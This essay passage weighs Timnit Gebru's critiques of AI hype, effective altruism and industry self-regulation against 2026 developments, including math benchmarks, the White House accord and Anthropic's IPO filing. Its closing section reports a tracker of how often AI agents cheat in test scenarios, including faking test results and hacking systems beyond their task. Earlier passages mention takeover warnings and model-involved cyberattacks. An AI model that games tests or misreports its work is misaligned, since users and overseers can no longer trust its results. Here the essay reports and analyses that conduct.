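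No Tech for Apartheid opposes Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google provides cloud computing to Israel. Democracy Now! reported in September 2022 that documents the Intercept had obtained that year indicated that Israel would get tools for detecting faces and sorting images automatically. Google told Fortune (2024) that it doesn't direct the project at military work "relevant to weapons or intelligence services," which the campaigners dispute. Google also fired employees who it said had disrupted its offices during protests. The documents describe what the tools could do but don't show how the army used them, and Google's statement about the contract's purpose doesn't rule out other uses.

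The argument about hype doesn't fit the war well. An army's program for finding more targets may work as intended, in which case people die because it is effective, not because somebody oversold it. The program could also be fast and frequently wrong, which may be worse. Gebru's argument about responsibility fits much better, because an officer who approves a strike is responsible for it no matter how accurate the program is.

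### A race between countries

Marx (2025) introduced the third conversation, *AI Hype Enters Its Geopolitics Era*, by calling AI "a geopolitical football." The show notes link to the Data Workers' Inquiry again, so the workers were still part of the discussion. But because countries are competing, companies can now answer anyone who asks them to slow down by saying that a rival country won't.

It also gives politicians a reason to repeat the companies' boasts. On September 29, 2026, President Trump announced voluntary safety standards at the White House alongside the leaders of several AI companies. According to the transcript in Goodman, he said the United States had "a very big lead" and would keep it. He also said he didn't know whether AI was bigger than the Industrial Revolution, "but everyone seems to think it is."

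A race can be real even when the people in it exaggerate. A country that slows down alone gives something up if another government would go ahead regardless. "Slow AI," as Gebru described it when she launched DAIR, offers no obvious reason to slow down to a government that believes its rivals won't. That would take an agreement between rivals, which is a much bigger undertaking than a federation of translation companies.

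### Whose views the internet represents

In August 2026 Gebru returned to a warning from the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. She told Democracy Now! that the internet "represents hegemonic views," meaning the views of dominant groups, and that Wikipedia is "overwhelmingly Western and male."

She had discussed the causes with Zuckerman three years earlier. Many people have no internet access, so they write none of the text. Developers then try to remove offensive pages with crude keyword lists, and the researcher William Agnew pointed out that some of those keywords also removed websites for queer people. Mark Díaz, a Google researcher, found that older Americans discuss age discrimination mostly on blogs, which make up too little of the training text. Old pages also stay in the training text after society's views on their content have changed.

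Gebru's remedy comes from a paper she wrote with Eun Seo Jo, who trained as a historian. Archivists decide what to look for and don't assume that their collections are neutral, and a reader can find out which institution made the decision. Jo and Gebru called this "interventionist" collecting, as opposed to "laissez-faire" collecting, in which developers take whatever is online and assume that it represents the world.

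A more capable model won't fix the imbalance, because it can't learn from a blog that nobody collected. But the training text doesn't fully determine what a chatbot writes, because companies train the model further with human feedback, and its answers reflect their choices too. Users can also ask for another point of view, but only if they know it exists. The best evidence of bias therefore comes from testing what a system produces, as Gebru and Buolamwini did with face analysis.

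### The record to December 2026

Marx's introduction in March 2025 also described the AI companies' "big promises" as failing to materialize. Gebru had expressed similar doubts in 2023, when Zuckerman asked her about models that seemed to gain abilities nobody had trained them for. She said, "I really just don't trust any of these claims."

Her reason was that researchers were breaking a basic rule of machine learning against testing a model on its training data. If a company trains a model on most of the internet and won't disclose what it used, the exam may be in the training data, and a high score may show only that the model memorized the answers. She cited a paper claiming that ChatGPT could pass MIT exams, which other researchers had quickly debunked. She made the same complaint to Scientific American in June 2026.

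It was a good objection to exam results, but it can't explain what AI did in mathematics in 2026. FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest tier came out in July 2025, four months after Marx's third interview, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* A determined skeptic might still suspect that the questions had leaked.

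An unsolved problem has no known answer that could leak. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that OpenAI published their computer-checked solution on September 8, 2026. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Even if he is right, OpenAI would have had only a method from him, not a finished proof. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) reports that in December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology.

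These results make Gebru's blanket distrust of claims about ability outdated, and they make "stochastic parrot" a poor guide to what the systems can do. If the proofs are still recombinations of training text, then recombination is far more powerful than the phrase suggests. Steven Johnson, whose New York Times article on language models Gebru had criticized in an interview with The Markup, now looks right to have replied at the time that "taking LLMs seriously is not just 'AI hype.'"

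The record is more mixed on whether the systems are useful and dependable. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Companies have kept their promises of more code, but not yet their promises of a comparable boom in useful software.

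*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly altered questions, their average fell to 86%. The researchers built the test from questions that some model had already gotten wrong, so everyday failure rates are probably lower. Even so, Gebru had a point when she complained to Goodman in October 2026 that nobody was discussing "faulty, unreliable systems." A doctor who relies on a model needs to know that it can misread a picture even if it can prove a theorem.

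Several of her other claims don't depend on how capable the systems are. The proof about fluid flow doesn't change what people in Egypt are paid or which blogs are missing from a training set. The 10,000 agents that worked on it were hardly a tool like a hammer, but people at OpenAI decided to run them, and the company would have been responsible if they had done damage.

Her worry about concentrated power grows stronger as the technology improves. Besides criticizing Meta's translation data, she asked Marx in 2023 to suppose that the company's claims were true. The money would then go to one company in one place, not to startups like Lesan or the people who speak the languages. If Meta's translator worked well, customers might no longer have a reason to hire Lesan.

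## Her case against effective altruism and warnings of extinction

Gebru attacked effective altruism in a Wired essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, in November 2022, the month Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. Bankman-Fried was one of the best-known donors to the movement, which tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Some of its members prioritize existential risk from AI, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Gebru accused them of treating AGI as inevitable and then offering to make it "a benevolent god rather than a devil." She wrote that many of the same people were behind the race to build ever larger language models.

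She developed the argument with Émile Torres at a live event in 2023, transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, and in a 2024 paper for the journal First Monday. She returned to it in autumn 2026 with Democracy Now! and with Duran. She makes four independent claims: that the AGI project has roots in eugenics, that a few rich people made AI safety prominent, that promises of utopia and warnings of extinction both put the same people in charge, and that the warnings help companies avoid the law.

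### Seven ideologies and their ancestry

The acronym TESCREAL began as a way to shorten a draft. Torres, a former longtermist, told the Truthdig audience that the same people kept appearing in several movements. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, had taken part in the extropian movement, expected the singularity and helped found longtermism. His institute had shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

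| Ideology | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves radically |
| Extropianism | The first organized transhumanist movement, from the early 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | An AI able to improve itself will soon leave human intelligence far behind |
| Cosmism (modern) | Humanity's successors should colonize space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better and reach truer beliefs |
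| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do as much good as possible |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future matter enormously in deciding what to do now |

The paper's historical argument connects eugenics to transhumanism. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, early eugenicists tried to improve the "human stock" by controlling who had children. Genetic engineering later offered a way to change people within a single generation, and transhumanists hoped to go beyond the human species altogether. In a simplified guide to the paper, Globaia dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957 and the movement to the late 1980s. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word, was a president of the British Eugenics Society.

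Gebru connects eugenics to AGI through Ben Goertzel, who worked on an early book about AGI and wrote a cosmist manifesto. She said he wanted AGI in order to create "post-humans." She had expected the connection to be roundabout and was surprised to find it so direct.

An idea's origins don't determine whether it is true or useful. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistics of correlation, and researchers looking for racial bias can use his mathematics without sharing his opinions. Gebru and Torres therefore need to show that the eugenicists' attitudes persist and still cause harm. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* claims that racism, ableism and other prejudices "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI" and result in harmful systems. Its evidence includes offensive statements by leading figures, a preoccupation with IQ, and approving citations of Charles Murray,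 whose writing on race and intelligence many scholars consider racist.

Such quotations are evidence about the people who wrote them, but they don't show that beliefs such as cosmism cause the faults in AI systems. Gebru's own research suggests a simpler explanation, since too few pictures of Black women in the training data could account for the errors documented in *Gender Shades*.

Adherents of the seven ideologies also disagree with one another. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, contrasts Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the rationalist community, with the investor Marc Andreessen. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely because he expects it to wipe out humanity, while Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths AI could prevent. Brennan accepts that the acronym helps outsiders notice what the two men share, such as the belief that AI will largely determine the future.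 But many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman, and Brennan complains that Torres tends to assume that anyone who holds one of the beliefs holds them all. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of the assumptions behind talk of AGI, likewise lists Gebru and Torres among skeptics who risk making their target look more uniform than it is.

The First Monday paper concedes that many people working on AGI don't subscribe to these worldviews. An engineer who has never heard of extropianism is therefore not a counterexample, which makes the argument harder to test. It then depends on whether the believers had enough money and influence to set the direction for everyone else.

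### Who paid for AI safety

More than a decade before the Truthdig event, an acquaintance told Gebru that the investor Peter Thiel had given the keynote at an effective altruism conference and called AI the most important thing to work on. She recalled that many people in her field laughed at Elon Musk when he compared AI to summoning the devil. By 2023, she said, she could no longer avoid people with these views because they were at the forefront of the funding.

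She pointed to DeepMind, which had early funding from Musk and Thiel, and to Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. She said most of Anthropic's money had come from Bankman-Fried. She also recommended Nitasha Tiku's reporting in the Washington Post on effective altruist money at Stanford. According to Jaiswal, the paper lists eight current and former billionaires as having together contributed tens of billions of dollars to the bundle.

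The money clearly helped, but we can't tell from that total how much of it paid for warnings. Andreessen is on the list, and he opposes the people who issue them. Bankman-Fried's money for Anthropic was an investment that helped build an AI company. That supports Gebru's complaint that the people who fear AGI keep funding it, but it isn't the same as paying researchers to say that AI is dangerous.

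The worry is also much older than the donors. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that would design better machines until they far surpassed human intelligence. Torres recalled that longtermists struggled for years to get Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, to take superintelligence seriously. Both eventually did. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and Bengio is a university professor, so neither needed to warn of extinction to sell a chatbot.

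Gebru found Bengio's change of mind "unfortunate." She told the Truthdig audience that he had talked to Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, and "all of a sudden" become a doomer. She wondered whether scientists join this "secular religion" to feel important. For Hinton, she pointed to his former student Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, and said much of what Hinton says on the subject makes no sense.

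Vanity and friendship can lead a scientist to accept a bad argument, but they don't show that the argument is bad. Hinton's defenders could just as easily say that Gebru dismisses extinction because her institute studies other harms. She has better grounds for resenting how extinction competes with those harms for attention. By her account, when CNN asked Hinton about the concerns she had lost her job over, he called them minuscule compared with his own.

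### Future people and present ones

Gebru objected to effective altruism before she knew the word "longtermism." Using data to decide where money does the most good seemed abstract to her, because donors never have to connect with the people near them. She also observed that eugenicists had wanted to do the most good possible.

Longtermism takes the abstraction further. Torres cited an estimate that 10<sup>58</sup> people could live in the future, compared with 1.3 billion people in severe poverty today. A project that reduced the chance of losing that future by one in a trillion would have an expected benefit of 10<sup>46</sup> lives, far more than ending poverty would. Gebru said this philosophy suits billionaires because, under it, they should save humanity instead of giving up their wealth. She imagined its message to Musk, whose company faced a large racial discrimination case: "Don't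 worry about this little concern of racial discrimination in your factory."

Brennan replies that philosophers in the movement treat arguments from minuscule probabilities as paradoxes to solve, and that people who devote their careers to AI risk generally think the danger is likely and near. Brennan adds that large effective altruist funders divide their money between present and future people, and that much of climate policy is also hard to justify without caring about people who aren't born yet. Brennan sees the real disagreement as factual, because whether people worry more about AI or the climate depends on whether they expect AI to kill everyone within 30 years.

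Gebru's criticism works against the longtermist argument that multiplies the risk of extinction by the number of possible future people, but it doesn't address people who fear AI simply because they don't want to die. In 2026, OpenAI board member Paul Christiano warned of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months, according to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026). Anyone who believes that has reason to worry about the eight billion people alive now, without counting another 10<sup>58</sup> in the future.

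Some effective altruists would rather work with her than argue. The Effective Altruism Forum post *how to engage with ai 4 social justice actors* says that her side should be "natural allies" and that she and Margaret Mitchell deserve as much support as possible, but it also quotes her tweet about "longtermism and effective altruism bullshit."

### Musk's answer in 2015

Gebru told Duran that she asked Musk in 2015 why he was so worried about AI, and whether climate change wasn't the existential risk. Musk answered that climate change wouldn't kill every human but that AI could. His answer follows from a strict definition of existential risk, which excludes a disaster that kills billions but leaves a viable population. But it ranks a merely possible danger above one that is already killing people, and, as Gebru recalls it, Musk didn't say how likely that danger was.

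She calls utopia and apocalypse "two sides of the same coin." As she told Duran, the coded message is that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys, the vanguards of humanity" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. Musk is her main example. He warned about AI after Google bought DeepMind, then helped found OpenAI. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause in AI development, and Gebru says he announced his own AI company the next day. He actually announced it in July, but he had registered it about two weeks before the letter came out, so he was already setting up an AI company when he called for the pause.

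Anthropic fits her description too. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026) reports that the company's plan for going public gives outside shareholders almost no control. A trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else, through a single share held by a company of theirs. The founders may have good reasons to distrust shareholders who want faster products, but the arrangement rests on the belief that they are the right people to decide.

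The argument doesn't fit Yudkowsky, who isn't asking to be in charge; he thinks nobody knows how to control such a system and nobody, including his friends, should build it. Torres, who according to Brennan also supports a moratorium on AI research, agrees with him on that policy but rejects most of his philosophy. Gebru's "slow AI" is also closer to a pause than her ridicule of the pause letter suggests, though she would start with different measures. When the Truthdig audience asked what to do instead, she proposed making companies disclose their training data, getting people's consent before using their work, and protecting workers.

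### Self-policing at the White House

By October 2026, Gebru was talking less about philosophy and more about the law. She told Goodman that Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were marketing their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody would hold them "liable through existing laws." She considers the extinction warnings overblown and says that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture."

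Gebru gave an example from 2023, when OpenAI told the US Congress that AI needed regulation, then suggested it might have to leave the European Union when the EU began to regulate it. The following year OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, and the governor vetoed it. Companies can evidently warn about AI in general and resist a particular law. But the warnings weren't an industry-wide strategy. Microsoft's Satya Nadella told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up," and Mark Zuckerberg had dismissed fears of an AI takeover as "more hysterical" than valid in 2016. If such fears were so useful with legislators, both men had a reason to encourage them.

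Two days before her interview, Trump and company leaders signed a voluntary White House accord that was the self-policing she described. The companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, said the companies would be "policing each other." The companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center made much the same objection as Gebru, calling for "robust legal liability" and regulation.

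It is less clear that extinction warnings produced this result. Trump defended the accord by citing economic growth and the race with China, and said that day that he would "never stifle" the technology. Amodei, who disagreed with him at the same event, said it had "very real risks." Trump wanted no restrictions and got none, and he could have done so without anyone mentioning extinction. A voluntary promise also doesn't cancel existing law, so a person harmed by a chatbot can still sue.

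Two months earlier, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had asked for something different. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) covered it on July 28 in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The signatories argued that no company or country could easily slow down alone, the problem that "slow AI" leaves unsolved.

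The statement's signatories don't ask for immunity from lawsuits or for companies to write the rules. They also don't ask companies to do anything immediately, so it was easy to sign. They include senior people such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic cofounder Jared Kaplan, whose companies might benefit if everyone slowed down while they were ahead. Still, many of the employees presumably own shares that would lose value in a real slowdown, so marketing seems a poor explanation for why more than a thousand of them signed.

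### The same accusation from David Sacks

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The essay outlines legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading labs, and let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

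These rules would be binding, so they aren't "self-regulation." They could still amount to regulatory capture if they cost Anthropic less than its rivals or shielded compliant companies from lawsuits. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Gebru uses the same phrase, but she and Sacks want nearly opposite things: she wants companies to prove that their products are safe before selling them, while the administration he advises has resisted limits on AI. Government power to stop a dangerous training run is closer to her position than to his.

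Existing law would not cover everything either. Over the summer of 2026, badly designed company experiments led to cyberattacks on government websites in Australia and the United States and on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the models involved were unreleased. Consumer protection law is awkward to apply when a model has no consumers yet. Laws against hacking may apply, but they often depend on what a person intended, which is hard to establish when an experiment goes wrong. MacCarthy and Beier therefore want rules for how companies develop and test models, as well as for what they sell.

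### An excuse not to go public?

Gebru also told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic were amplifying the danger ahead of their stock market listings and then "using it as an excuse not to IPO." Anthropic had filed to go public on October 26, ten days before Duran released the episode. She may have recorded the interview earlier, or had OpenAI mainly in mind, but what she said about Anthropic was out of date by the time listeners heard it. Her two claims are also hard to reconcile. If talk of danger attracts investors, one would expect a company to use it to sell shares. If the same talk also explains a delay, almost anything the company does will confirm her theory.

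She could make a better argument from the filing. Kornbluh quotes its warning that Anthropic "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify," and gives the company's valuation as $1.5 trillion. Companies disclose risks in these documents partly because investors can sue over the ones they hide. The warning may therefore protect Anthropic from its shareholders, but it does nothing for a member of the public harmed by one of those models. This protection is narrower and more ordinary than the one Gebru alleges, and it would apply equally to a company in any industry.

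### Faulty or dangerous

Gebru contrasts the "faulty, unreliable systems" that companies sell with the superpowerful ones they describe. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published figures that make this contrast hard to maintain. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, cheat in 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

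An agent that cheats is faulty because it hasn't done what its user asked, and if nobody fixes the fault, it becomes more dangerous as the agent becomes more capable. A weak agent that fakes a test result wastes a few hours of someone's time, while one that is good at hacking may break into a computer it was supposed to leave alone. This doesn't show that agents will exterminate anyone, and we can't estimate how likely that is from a test of 25 scenarios. But the people who warn about extinction are often describing the same fault in a much more capable system.

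The figures support Gebru's argument about responsibility. One of Google's models cheats almost eight times as much as another, so the nature of AI alone doesn't explain the cheating, and a company that releases the worse model has made a choice. Anthropic also comes close to admitting her point that nobody can properly test a system without a defined task when it warns investors about unverifiable behavior. She wants companies to stop building such systems, while Amodei wants to keep building them under government supervision.
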